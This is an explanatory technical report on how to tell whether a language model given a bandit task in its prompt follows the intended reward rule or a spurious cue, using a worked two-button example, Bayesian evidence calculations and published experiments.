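# How to tell whether a language model in a bandit task has learned the reward pattern or a spurious cue

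## What is a bandit task, and what would it mean to learn its pattern?

In a bandit task, a chooser repeatedly picks among options whose average rewards it does not know at the start. The name comes from a gambler in front of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out at different rates. Medical trials were an early motivation. A doctor wants to find the best treatment, but some patients will get a worse one in the meantime. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists recommendation and online advertising among the present uses.

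Researchers now also give bandit tasks to large language models. They put the rules and a record of past rounds in the prompt, the text the model receives, and the model answers with its next choice. A model that chooses well may have learned what the rewards depend on, or it may be following an irrelevant cue that happened to correlate with them.

### Arms, rounds and regret

Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines the basic version by K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round t the learner picks an arm a_t and receives a reward, a random draw from a distribution that belongs to that arm and never changes. In the simplest case the reward is 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 describes the arm completely. Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a, and μ* for the largest of these means. The regret after T rounds is then

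R(T) = μ* · T − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)],

which is the reward lost, on average, by not always choosing the best arm. If one arm pays 60% of the time and the other 40%, every choice of the worse arm adds 0.2 to the regret, even when that particular choice happened to pay.

The learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose, so it has to sometimes explore, trying an arm to find out about it, and sometimes exploit, taking the arm that looks best so far. A learner that only exploits can get stuck on the worse arm permanently. Suppose it tries both arms once, and the 60% arm gives no reward while the 40% arm does. This happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The worse arm's average will then always be above zero, while the better arm's average stays at zero, so the learner never tries the better arm again.

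In a contextual bandit, the learner observes something before each choice, such as a website visitor's location or device. The literature calls this the context, but "round features" is less confusing here because a language model's context is also the text it is given. The mean reward of arm a becomes μ(a | x), where x stands for the features of the round. An arm that is good for one x may be bad for another, so the learner needs a policy, which maps features to arms. Regret measures the learner's shortfall against the policy that picks the best arm for every x.

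Irrelevant features make this harder. The simplest method that Slivkins analyses runs a separate bandit learner for each possible value of x, and the bound on its regret grows with the square root of the number of possible values. Each irrelevant yes-or-no feature doubles that number.

### Two buttons, a number and a lamp

Take a room with a blue button, a green button, a screen and a lamp. The screen shows a number that is either high or low, equally often. When the number is high, blue pays 1 with probability 0.8 and green with probability 0.2. When it is low, the probabilities are the other way round. The lamp is red or white and has no effect on either button, but in 90% of past rounds its colour agrees with the number: red with high, white with low. Here is a short history of ten rounds, with the rewards of both buttons:

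| Round | Number | Lamp | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | red | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | low | white | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | low | white | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | high | red | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | high | red | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | low | white | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | high | white | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | low | white | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | high | red | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | low | white | 0 | 1 |

Blue paid in four of the five high rounds and one of the five low ones. It also paid more often under a red lamp (three of four rounds) than under a white one (two of six). Over a long history, blue's rate settles at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 under a red lamp and 0.26 under a white one, so the lamp alone would be a good guide to whether blue pays.

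Only rounds in which lamp and number disagree can show whether the number or the lamp sets the odds, and the table has one such round, round 7. If both hypotheses use the same probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, and the two buttons' draws are independent, the other nine rounds are equally probable under both. In round 7 blue paid and green did not. The probability of that result is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 if the number sets the odds and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if the lamp does, so this one round provides all the table's evidence, 16 to 1 for the number.

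If the lamp had agreed with the number every time, no learner could have told from the history which of the two to learn. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) created a similar case in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network learned to tell them apart by position. Nothing in its training data indicated that it should use shape instead, so it seems a little harsh to call this a failure to learn. That objection no longer applies when the lamp and the number agree only 90% of the time, provided that the history is long enough to contain a fair number of disagreements.

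### The task in a prompt

A language model can attempt such a task without further training. In-context learning, as Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, means that the prompt contains the problem description and the data, while the model's parameters (its weights) stay fixed. They told the model it was either someone pressing coloured buttons or a recommendation engine placing advertisements. They gave the history either as a raw list of rounds or as a summary of each arm's number of plays and average reward. Three further choices of wording and answer format brought the total to 32 prompt designs for the same mathematical problem.

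*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) adapts the button task to contextual bandits by adding a television to the room. The model is told that the rewards may depend on the numbers on the screen, but not that the dependence is linear. It is given the numbers and rewards from past rounds and asked for the button that will maximise the reward in the next round only. The lamp example needs just one more item per round, so a line of its history might read "Round 1: number high, lamp red; blue gave 1, green gave 0." The query follows the history and describes the new round, for which the model must choose a button.

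In-context reinforcement learning occurs when rewards in the prompt change what a model does next. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) write the model's policy as π_θ(a | s, C), the probability of action a given the current observation s and the accumulated record C, with the weights θ fixed. They expect performance to improve as C grows, and call this in-context improvement. Run and Ding (*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, 2026) add that the prompt must contain evidence the model can use to change its later decisions in a direction relevant to the task. Conditioning on the prompt is therefore not enough, since a model that presses blue because it is biased toward the word "blue" does that too.

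### Fixed histories and online runs

The experimenter can write the history in advance, give every model the same record and ask for one choice. Alternatively, the model can play from the first round, with each choice and its reward added to the prompt before the next query. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) makes the same distinction between passive learning, in which the learner is given the data and only has to generalise, and bandits, in which the learner's decisions determine which rewards it observes.

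In an online run, a bad choice late in the game is hard to interpret. The model may have misread its evidence, never collected it, or been exploring sensibly, and the late choices alone don't show which. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had GPT-4 play a task with five arms, one paying 60% of the time and the others 40%. With their most basic prompt and 500 rounds, more than 60% of the runs ended in what they call a suffix failure, meaning that after some early rounds the model never chose the best arm again. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but the choices of newer models can be ambiguous in the same way.

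The lamp makes this worse. If a model presses blue whenever the lamp is red, blue will fail four times in five when the number is low, and the model's data won't show that green would have been rewarded on those rounds. A model that chooses by the number collects different data from the same rounds, so after a hundred rounds the two models differ in both their data and how they choose.

Fixed histories avoid this. Outside the language-model literature, the setting is called an offline contextual bandit. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) defines it as finding a good policy from a fixed dataset collected under one or more earlier policies. In their exploit puzzles, Harris and Slivkins also show the rewards of all arms in every past round, as the table above does, so no arm lacks data because nobody tried it.

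Even with a fixed history, a model's choice can depend on how that history was generated. Krishnamurthy and colleagues sampled 50 histories of 30 rounds from each of several sources and asked for a single choice after each history. In one prompt design, GPT-3.5 picked the arm with the best average so far in 50% of the histories generated by random choices and 84% of those generated by UCB, a standard algorithm that favours arms with high or still uncertain averages. The standard algorithms were also sensitive to the source of the history. UCB chose the least-tried arm in 46% of the random histories and 9% of its own. Interpreting a single choice after a fixed history therefore requires knowing how the history was generated.

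### Intended rule, spurious cue, shortcut

Let x be the list of all round features and S a subset of them. Expected reward depends only on the arm and on S if

μ(a | x) = μ(a | x′) for every arm a, whenever x and x′ agree on the features in S.

Let S be the smallest subset for which this holds. The intended rule is the way the designer made reward depend on the arm and S. In the example, S contains only the number. Changing the lamp doesn't change the expected reward, since μ(blue | high, red) and μ(blue | high, white) are both 0.8.

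S can include more features, and their effects can depend on one another. Harris and Slivkins also wrote a puzzle in words, in which the model reads about the time of day, an animal, a tool, some food, an item on a table and a coloured button, and then chooses an action such as eating the food. Under the easier of their two reward schemes, eating cake has an expected reward of 0.8, and neither the time of day nor the item on the table affects the expected reward of any action. Under the harder scheme, both belong to S, though partly in combination with other features. For example, a green button is worth pressing in the morning and a yellow one in the afternoon, unless there is a bear in the room.

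A spurious cue is something that reward does not depend on, but that either correlates with reward in the history, as the lamp does, or seems to signal it, as a button labelled "jackpot" would. A shortcut is a way of choosing that relies on a spurious cue, such as pressing blue whenever the lamp is red.

Researchers use the term "spurious correlation" in different ways. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a correlation is spurious if it links the target to a feature that is not relevant to the intended solution, however strong the correlation is, and it leads to a shortcut once a model bases its decisions on it. This report uses the terms in a similar way. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, use "spurious correlation" informally for the model's own dependence on something that an analyst thinks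 should not matter. Statisticians mostly mean a correlation that is not causal, and *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that such a correlation may be stable and quite useful. For example, tides do not change the light at night, but both vary with the phase of the moon. Relying on such a correlation becomes a problem when the association shifts. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives the example of reviews in which pizza tends to go with praise and sushi with complaint. If the association were reversed in another set of reviews, a predictor that had learned the first pattern would do badly.

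For photographs of birds, someone has to decide that plumage is relevant and the water in the background is not, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". A bandit task leaves less room for dispute because the designer wrote the reward function, and S can be read from it. But Saengkyongam and colleagues show that unobserved variables change which features a policy should use. In the example, following the lamp is a shortcut only because the model can see the number on the screen. If the screen were off, the lamp would be the best guide available, and following it would earn 0.74 per round.

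### What "learned the pattern" will mean

Here, a model has learned the pattern if its choices follow S when other things change. First, with the history held fixed, changing a feature outside S should not change the choice. Second, changing the features in S should change the choice whenever it changes which arm is best. Veitch and colleagues formalise the first requirement, for predictors in general, as counterfactual invariance, which means that the prediction stays the same when only the thing that should not matter is different. The first requirement is not enough by itself, because a model that always presses blue ignores the lamp but has learned nothing. Both requirements matter in a conflict case, such as a low number under a red lamp, where the intended rule picks green and the lamp shortcut picks blue.

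Both parts can hold to a degree. In *Batched Online Contextual Sparse Bandits with Sequential Inclusion of Features*, Swiers, Prabanantham and Maher (2024) measured the first part for ordinary bandit algorithms. They simulated a task with five arms and twenty features, ten of them irrelevant, and estimated how often an algorithm's choice changed when they redrew only the irrelevant ones. Averaged over the run, the choice changed about 20% of the time for a standard algorithm given all twenty features, and about 7% of the time for their own method, which admits a feature only once there is enough evidence that it matters. The irrelevant features had no built-in correlation with reward, but noise in the estimates was enough to make them affect choices. It would therefore be unsurprising if even a competent learner with a short history depended somewhat on the lamp.

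A language model has learned the pattern, as meant here, if its choices follow the number and don't change when the lamp does, whatever process produces them. This makes no claim about understanding. The model might run something like a regression, or reason its way to the number in words. It might also match the task to one from its training and act as if it were that task. Moeini and colleagues mention the hypothesis that early in-context agents did this.

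## Why can a high score not show which rule the model follows?

In the two-button example, a model that follows the lamp picks the better button on 90% of ordinary queries, which come from the same source as the history. It earns an average of 0.74 per query, compared with 0.50 for a model that guesses and 0.80 for one that follows the number, as intended. Following the lamp therefore achieves four fifths of the possible gain over guessing. On conflict cases, the model that follows the lamp averages 0.2, while the one that follows the number still averages 0.8.

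### What a shortcut costs

The same arithmetic works for any shortcut. For a query with features x, let a*(x) be the arm that the intended rule picks and s(x) the arm that the shortcut picks. On that query the shortcut loses μ(a*(x) | x) − μ(s(x) | x), which is zero whenever the two arms are the same. If they are the same in a share q of the queries, and Δ is the average loss over the rest, then

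average reward of the shortcut = average reward of the intended rule − (1 − q) · Δ.

In the example, this is 0.80 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.74. If a test contains only conflict cases, q is 0, so the whole gap of 0.6 appears in the score.

A shortcut barely lowers the average reward if either 1 − q or Δ is small, so that score can hide it. Suppose the buttons paid with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and the lamp agreed with the number only half the time. A model that followed the lamp would pick the better button only half the time, but it would lose just 0.05 per query, less than the 0.06 above. The fraction of queries on which the model picks the best arm doesn't depend on Δ, but it still depends on q.

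In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a case where Δ was close to zero. They trained agents by reinforcement learning to answer questions with a web search tool and a Python interpreter. Every factual question in the training set carried a tag that looked like search metadata but did not indicate which tool the question required. When they put the tag on school maths problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, against 0.9% without the tag. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so a test of final answers would have missed nearly all of the change in tool use.

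A score of 90% also doesn't show that the model follows the lamp. A model that follows the number but presses the wrong button by mistake in one query out of ten gets the same score. A linear model can also score about 70% on a task whose rule is not linear. In conflict cases, where the number and the lamp indicate different buttons, the model that follows the number with occasional mistakes still picks the better button 90% of the time, while a model that follows the lamp never does.

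### When the history cannot decide

Suppose that lamp and number had agreed in every past round. Write N for the hypothesis that the number sets the odds and L for the hypothesis that the lamp does. By Bayes' rule,

P(N | history) / P(L | history) = [P(N) / P(L)] × [P(history | N) / P(history | L)].

If N and L use the same probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, each round is equally probable under both. The likelihood ratio therefore stays at 1 however many rounds the learner sees, and the learner ends with the odds it started with. The data don't favor either rule, so a learner that follows the lamp has not made an inference error. Only prior knowledge or an instruction in the prompt can decide between the two.

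This is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to a training procedure that could return many predictors with similar error on held-out data. This becomes a problem when those predictors behave differently on data from elsewhere. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines the degree of underspecification by how many ways of fitting the data lead to different predictions outside it. Testing on held-out rounds from the same room would not show which rule the model follows, because the lamp and the number agree in those rounds too.

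Agents that learn by trial and error have the same problem. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that stay competent in new surroundings but pursue the wrong goal, because something else coincided with reward during training. In one of the games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a simulated mouse should reach a piece of cheese but may learn to head for the corner instead. All the training methods did well on levels where the two goals led to the same behavior. The experimenters also scored each trained mouse as if the corner had been the goal. On levels where the goals led to different behavior, mice that scored badly on reaching the cheese tended to score well on reaching the corner, so they had not simply lost the ability to navigate.

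*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes acquired shortcuts, which a language model picks up from the examples in its prompt, from instinctive ones, which it already has. In terms of Bayes' rule, an instinctive preference is part of the prior odds. A history in which the two rules always agree therefore measures only the prior odds, which may be useful to know but doesn't test learning.

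### How fast conflict rounds build evidence

In a conflict round, lamp and number disagree. Round 7 of the example history, with a high number and a white lamp, was one, and its result favoured the number by 16 to 1. The same kind of round can also favour neither hypothesis, or favour the lamp:

| Blue | Green | Probability under N | Probability under L | Factor in favour of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
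| 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1/16 |

If N is true, the logarithm of the factor averages (0.64 − 0.04) × ln 16, or about 1.66. A typical conflict round therefore multiplies the odds by about 5.3, and three such rounds multiply them by almost 150. If the history showed only the pressed button's reward, each round would give a factor of 4 or 1/4, and the typical factor would fall to 2.3. These figures assume that the learner knows the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A learner that also has to estimate them needs more rounds.

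How well a history distinguishes the two hypotheses therefore depends on the number of conflict rounds, not the length of the history. When lamp and number agree 90% of the time, 35% of ten-round histories contain no conflict round. Even with three conflict rounds, there is about a 10% chance that the evidence favours the lamp or neither hypothesis. An experimenter who writes the history can calculate the odds it gives for each hypothesis, and should do so before calling a lamp-following model wrong.

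Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, checked this relationship in a task where they could compute the evidence exactly. A learner saw pairs of numbers with a result and had to infer whether the operation was addition, subtraction or multiplication, all modulo 17. The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under all three, so a prompt with only such examples contains no evidence about the operation. The evidence per example grew in proportion to the share of examples that distinguished the operations. Small networks trained on the task showed the same dependence. After 64 examples, the networks' average error was 0.048 when a quarter of the examples distinguished the operations and 0.003 when all of them did.

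A large language model may not use evidence at the rate Bayes' rule allows. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models' predictions of biased coin flips broadly followed Bayesian updating, and that most of the deviation came from poor priors. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fits models' behaviour better by assuming that evidence grows less than linearly with the number of examples, in which case the tenth conflict round would add less evidence than the first.

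Reasoning before answering seems to bring models' probabilities much closer to those given by Bayes' rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) had models identify invented proteins from a series of experiments. Models without reasoning violated Bayes' rule, while modern reasoning models computed the correct probabilities exactly if a formula for them existed.

*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studied how models combine examples with an instruction that may be wrong. The models had to estimate an average from a few numbers and a precise hint, which had a 10% chance of being false. The hint helped an ideal Bayesian as much as 5.0 extra examples would, but it was worth only 0.3 examples to a predictor that never revised its trust in the hint. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the ideal Bayesian with reasoning on, but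 with reasoning off the hint was worth only about 1 example to them. A prompt saying that the lamp is only decoration should work similarly. When the lamp and the reward pattern agree in every round, the prompt can settle which one the model should follow. If the prompt might be false, the model can check it against rounds where the two disagree.

### Four kinds of query

To find out which rule a model follows, the experimenter can keep one history fixed and ask, in separate prompts, about all four combinations of number and lamp. Each combination should come up equally often, since only one ordinary query in ten is a conflict case. Unlike shuffling the lamp colours in the past rounds, this leaves the model's evidence as it was. The table gives the choices that five simple rules would make, and how often each would pick the better button:

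| Rule | High, red | High, white | Low, red | Low, white | Better button, ordinary queries | Better button, conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the number | blue | blue | green | green | 100% | 100% |
| Follow the lamp | blue | green | blue | green | 90% | 0% |
| Blue only if high and red | blue | green | green | green | 95% | 50% |
| Blue if high or red | blue | blue | blue | green | 95% | 50% |
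| Always blue | blue | blue | blue | blue | 50% | 50% |

The top four rules make the same choices whenever lamp and number agree, so asking more of those queries cannot separate them. A single score for all conflict cases is not enough either. Three of the rules get 50% on it, as does random guessing, so the two kinds of conflict case need separate scores.

Real models may also mix rules. Suppose a model follows the number in a share n of its choices and the lamp in a share l, and otherwise presses a button regardless of both, blue in a share b of all choices. Its rates of pressing blue are then

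- high, red: n + l + b
- high, white: n + b
- low, red: l + b
- low, white: b

For example, if the blue rates are 95%, 75%, 25% and 5%, then n is 70%, l is 20% and b is 5%. In the remaining 5% of choices, the model presses green regardless of the cues. This model would pick the better button in 93% of ordinary queries, more often than the pure lamp model, even though the lamp determines a fifth of its choices.

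If the mixture describes the model, changing the lamp from white to red should raise the blue rate by the same amount, l, whether the number is high or low. If the two increases differ, the model is combining the cues, and n and l no longer describe it. For example, a model that presses blue only when the number is high and the lamp is red shows an increase only when the number is high. Averages over many histories don't show whether the model switches between the cues on each history or follows the lamp on some histories and the number on others. Repeating the queries on a single history can distinguish these two cases.

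### Tests with ambiguous examples

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test on text classification before anyone ran it on bandit prompts. They showed sixteen labelled examples to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, and two features of the examples predicted the label equally well. In one prompt, positive film reviews had label 1 and negative restaurant reviews had label 0, so the label could mean sentiment or topic. They then asked about 1,200 texts on which the two features disagreed, such as praise for a steak, split equally between the two kinds of disagreement, and counted how often the answers matched each feature.

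In the film and restaurant example, the answers followed sentiment 92.4% of the time and topic 7.6%. An instruction to classify by topic reversed this to 1.1% and 98.9%. Using "movie" and "food" as labels instead of 1 and 0 also reversed the preference. When the task was to compare two texts, the base model tended to rely on shallow features such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned version preferred the features that the datasets were built to test. None of these preferences was a mistake, because the sixteen examples fit both features.

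Si and colleagues replaced half of the examples with conflict cases whose labels followed the feature they wanted the model to use. These labels had no noise, so one such example was logically enough to rule out the other feature, and the model had eight. When the wanted feature was the less usual one, the instruction-trained model made little use of this evidence, and its average agreement with that feature rose only from 30.5% to 51.6%. Adding a short explanation to each ambiguous example worked better, raising agreement to 64.3%.

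Both are old models, and later results are mixed. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, reached 95% accuracy even when seven of its ten examples were ambiguous. Tong and colleagues asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to name the sport that went with a country. Its accuracy fell from 27% with two ambiguous examples to 20% with eight, but rose from 42% to 60% when the examples narrowed down the rule. None of these tests involves rewards that vary by chance. Because bandit rewards do, a bandit history needs more conflict rounds to give the same evidence as a few noise-free labels.

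Fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, allows larger tests of which feature a model follows, but the results apply to prompts only by analogy. In experiments from 2026, a small Qwen model learned to sort texts in which two features always went together, for example Spanish code and English prose, and then had to sort Spanish prose and English code. It sorted them by language. Across 663 such pairs, made from 37 features, a single strength rating for each feature predicted which one the model would follow in 92% of the pairs not used to fit the ratings. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features. Adding counterexamples could shift the model to the weaker feature, and the effect depended on their number rather than their share of the data, as with conflict rounds in a history. When two features were about equally strong, some 40% of the training runs produced a model that gave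 nearly every text the same label, which a single score for all conflict cases would record as an even split. Putting the examples in the prompt instead gave a roughly similar ranking in a check on 32 pairs, but a model of that size could barely learn the task from a prompt.

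## Is a wrong choice a sign of a spurious cue or of a failed calculation?

A wrong choice can come from a spurious cue, a failed calculation or a lack of evidence. Suppose green is the better button after a low number, but a model sees a low number under a red lamp and presses blue. It may be following the lamp, which is the spurious cue. It may instead have tried to work out how often each button gave a reward after low numbers and got the averages wrong. Or, if it has been playing from the first round, it may have pressed green too rarely to have much evidence about it.

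### How the errors differ

A miscalculation causes a wrong choice only if it changes which arm looks better. Suppose a model estimates the average reward of two arms, each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation s. If the true averages differ by g, the model ranks the arms wrongly with probability Φ(−g / (s√2)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With s = 0.1, this probability is 36% for a gap of 0.05, 8% for a gap of 0.2, and almost zero for a gap of 0.6, as between the buttons in the example. A model that follows the lamp presses the wrong button in every conflict case, however large the gap.

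There is some direct evidence for both patterns. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), all the models had trouble comparing two numbers less than about 7% apart. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), where arm names biased the models' choices, the results stayed stable when the experimenters changed the reward variance.

The length of the history should also help to distinguish a spurious cue from a failed calculation. A longer history should cause more miscalculation, but it also contains more conflict rounds, which should weaken a preference for the lamp that the model picked up from the data. Models get worse at combining many scattered facts as the text grows. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports that one Qwen3 model answered 92.6% of such questions correctly with 32,000 tokens of text, but only 59.6% with 200,000. Models also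 have trouble keeping several tallies at once. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), they could reliably count one word in a passage but did much worse with several. The lamp example needs eight tallies, one for each combination of number, lamp and button.

| Cause | Where the errors are | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalculation | Close arms, long histories and many features, under either lamp colour | A larger gap, a summary of the averages, or code |
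| Too little exploration | Whole online runs in which the model dropped the best arm early | A fixed history that shows every arm's reward |
| Following the lamp | Conflict cases, at small and large gaps alike | Removing the lamp |

A model can make the same error consistently without following a cue. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), a Qwen model that miscounted lists of 11 common words typically answered 12, and when it miscounted lists of 15 it typically answered 14. An error like that can favour the same button every time. It counts as following the lamp only if it changes when the lamp does.

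A wrong choice can also have both causes. Blue's success rate differs by 0.60 between high and low numbers and by 0.48 between red and white lamps. A model that estimates these differences roughly, or from a short history, could conclude that the lamp is the better predictor. Its errors would then follow the lamp, although they began as a miscalculation. Widening the gap between the buttons would reduce these errors, but slowly, because the number's advantage over the lamp (0.12 here) is only a fifth of that gap. A better check is to give the model each button's average reward for all four combinations of number and lamp, with the number of rounds behind each average. If it still follows the lamp, poor arithmetic on the history is not the reason.

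### The exploit puzzles

In February 2025, Harris and Slivkins first posted their exploit puzzles, in which the history includes every arm's reward. They have since added GPT-5 models. In the five-arm puzzle, one arm gives a reward with probability 1/2 + Δ/2 and the other four with probability 1/2 − Δ/2. The prompt lists T rounds of rewards, and the model has to name the arm with the highest average so far. For each T, they used ten tasks at each of ten values of Δ from 0 to 0.5.

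Harris and Slivkins grade the model's answer against the average rewards in the history, not the true reward probabilities, so a lucky streak cannot make a correct calculation count as wrong. They measure difficulty by the empirical gap ε, the difference between the highest and second-highest average rewards. FracCorrect(ε, T) is the share of correct answers among all tasks with T rounds and a gap of at most ε.

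Because this measure is cumulative, errors at small gaps lower the whole curve. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks have a gap of at most 0.1, and a model gets 24 of those 40 right and 56 of the other 60. The curve is at 60% for a gap of 0.1 and ends at 80%, but the model's accuracy on the tasks with larger gaps is 93%. Anyone looking for a spurious cue needs the accuracy at larger gaps, because errors there are the ones that may come from a cue.

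GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse as the history got longer and the gap got smaller, as one would expect if they were miscalculating. GPT-5-mini answered every task correctly. It is implausible that a model at least that good would choose wrongly because it couldn't average a few columns of zeros and ones.

The numerical contextual puzzle is harder, because the model has to fit a rule. Each arm a has a mean reward

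μ(a | x) = θ_a · x + γ_a,

where x is a list of d numbers between −1 and 1. Harris and Slivkins draw the coefficients in θ_a at random from the same range and the constant γ_a from between −1/4 and 1/4. They then add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every reward. The correct answer is the arm with the highest true mean for the query, and the effective gap is its lead over the second-best arm.

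Even a perfect calculation sometimes gives the wrong answer, because the noise is as large as the effects. A least-squares fit to T rounds predicts the difference between two arms with a typical error of about √(2(d + 1) / T). With two features, that error is 0.24 after 100 rounds and 0.08 after 1,000. A wrong choice is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the model when the effective gap is 0.05, but strong evidence when the gap is 1. Harris and Slivkins run linear regression on the same data to show what was achievable. The comparison slightly favours the regression because it assumes that the rule is linear.

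With one feature, two arms and 50 rounds, GPT-4 was nearly perfect. With two features and two arms, GPT-5 models generally beat GPT-4 models of similar size. Performance fell as the numbers of arms, features and rounds grew. With five arms, five features and 1,000 rounds, GPT-4o picked the best arm less than half the time. On a film recommendation task with 20 films and 200 past rounds, GPT-5.2 earned an average of 3.46 out of 5, while regression earned 4.06. The rewards had no noise, so randomness in the past rewards cannot explain the difference.

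Every feature in the numerical puzzle affects the rewards, so these errors cannot come from an irrelevant feature. They could still come from, for example, a preference for the word "blue", which FracCorrect alone would not show. Miscalculation seems more likely because performance fell as the problem got larger.

Other results suggest that fitting a rule from a prompt is sometimes easier. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) compared five language models with three standard machine-learning methods on 20 scientific datasets. With five examples in the prompt, the language models' median score was higher on 19 datasets. With 100 examples, the two groups scored about the same. The language models' lead with five examples seems to come from combining the examples with what the models already associate with the variable names. These associations help when the names are informative, but in a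 bandit task they could equally be a shortcut.

### What a code interpreter changes

Harris and Slivkins also let GPT-4 and GPT-4o run Python code on the puzzle with two arms and two features. Both models improved substantially, and GPT-4 with code did better than GPT-5.2 without it. Since the model and the data were the same, much of the earlier shortfall probably came from failing to carry out the calculation correctly. The GPT-4 experiment took more than six hours and about $70 with code, compared with under five minutes and a few dollars without it.

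An interpreter doesn't help a model choose the right calculation. On the harder version of the puzzle that Harris and Slivkins wrote in words, GPT-4o with the interpreter did worse than every other set-up.

A model that chooses better when it can write code may still have been following a spurious cue without it. If the code fits a regression on both the number and the lamp, the lamp's coefficient should come out near zero, so the code removes lamp-following as well as arithmetic slips. If the code averages the rewards by lamp colour alone, the model will follow the lamp more precisely than before. The experimenter should therefore read the code as well as the final choice.

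A model can also calculate correctly and then choose a different action from the one its calculation supports. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls this the knowing-doing gap. The experimenters had Gemma 2 27B write out UCB, compute each arm's value and then act. They compared the model's values with the true ones, and its action with the one that has the highest UCB value. In a contextual puzzle, an experimenter could also ask the model to estimate each button's reward and then choose a button. If the estimate is highest for green but the model presses blue, something other than the estimates determined the choice.

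### When the model never tried the best arm

In an online run, a model can calculate correctly and still choose the wrong arm because it hasn't explored enough. Krishnamurthy and colleagues recorded how often GPT-4 chose the arm with the best average so far, in the task with one 60% arm and four 40% arms. With a raw list of past rounds, it did so 52% of the time, though some of its other choices may have been sensible exploration. A summary of each arm's plays and average reward solved the calculation problem, raising the figure to 99%. But GPT-4 still didn't explore. In six of the ten runs with the summary, it never chose the truly best arm in the second half of the game, compared with five of ten with the raw list.

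The only set-up that worked combined the summary with a hint to balance exploration and exploitation and a repeated instruction to reason step by step. Across 40 runs of 200 rounds, GPT-4 never chose the best arm during the second half in 3% of runs, compared with 12% when a raw list replaced the summary. Asking GPT-4 for a probability for each arm caused the opposite problem, as it kept choosing all five arms about equally often instead of settling on the best one.

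Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLVE*, extended these tests to more arms, other reward distributions and contextual bandits. They scored each set-up by its win rate, the share of comparisons with other set-ups in which it earned significantly more. In non-contextual tasks, replacing the raw history with a summary raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's win rate from 45.5% to 60.0%, but lowered that of the much smaller Gemma 9B from 10.5% to 5.3%. UCB reached 90.6%. Contextual bandits have no such simple summary, so they gave the model a predicted reward and an exploration bonus for each arm, and it only had to add the two and compare the totals. Gemini 1.5 Pro's win rate rose from 7.1% to 64.3%, still well below the 96.4% of the algorithm that supplied the numbers. Because this help covered both calculation and exploration, the improvement does not show which of them the model had lacked.

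A cleaner separation comes from asking what an ideal chooser could have earned from the model's own record. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, write

R* − R = (R* − R_o) + (R_o − R),

where R is the agent's reward, R* the highest possible reward, and R_o the reward of an ideal chooser who knows only what the agent has observed. The first bracket is the loss from missing information and the second is the loss from not using the information available. They applied this to mazes and rooms with fixed rewards, but the same formula works for average rewards in a bandit task.

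Suppose a model follows the lamp in an online run. It presses green under white lamps, where most numbers are low, so it soon has evidence that green yields high rewards after low numbers. With the same evidence, an ideal chooser who knew that the lamp was irrelevant could earn 0.80 per round, while the model earns 0.74. The whole loss of 0.06 is in the second bracket, so more exploration would not help.

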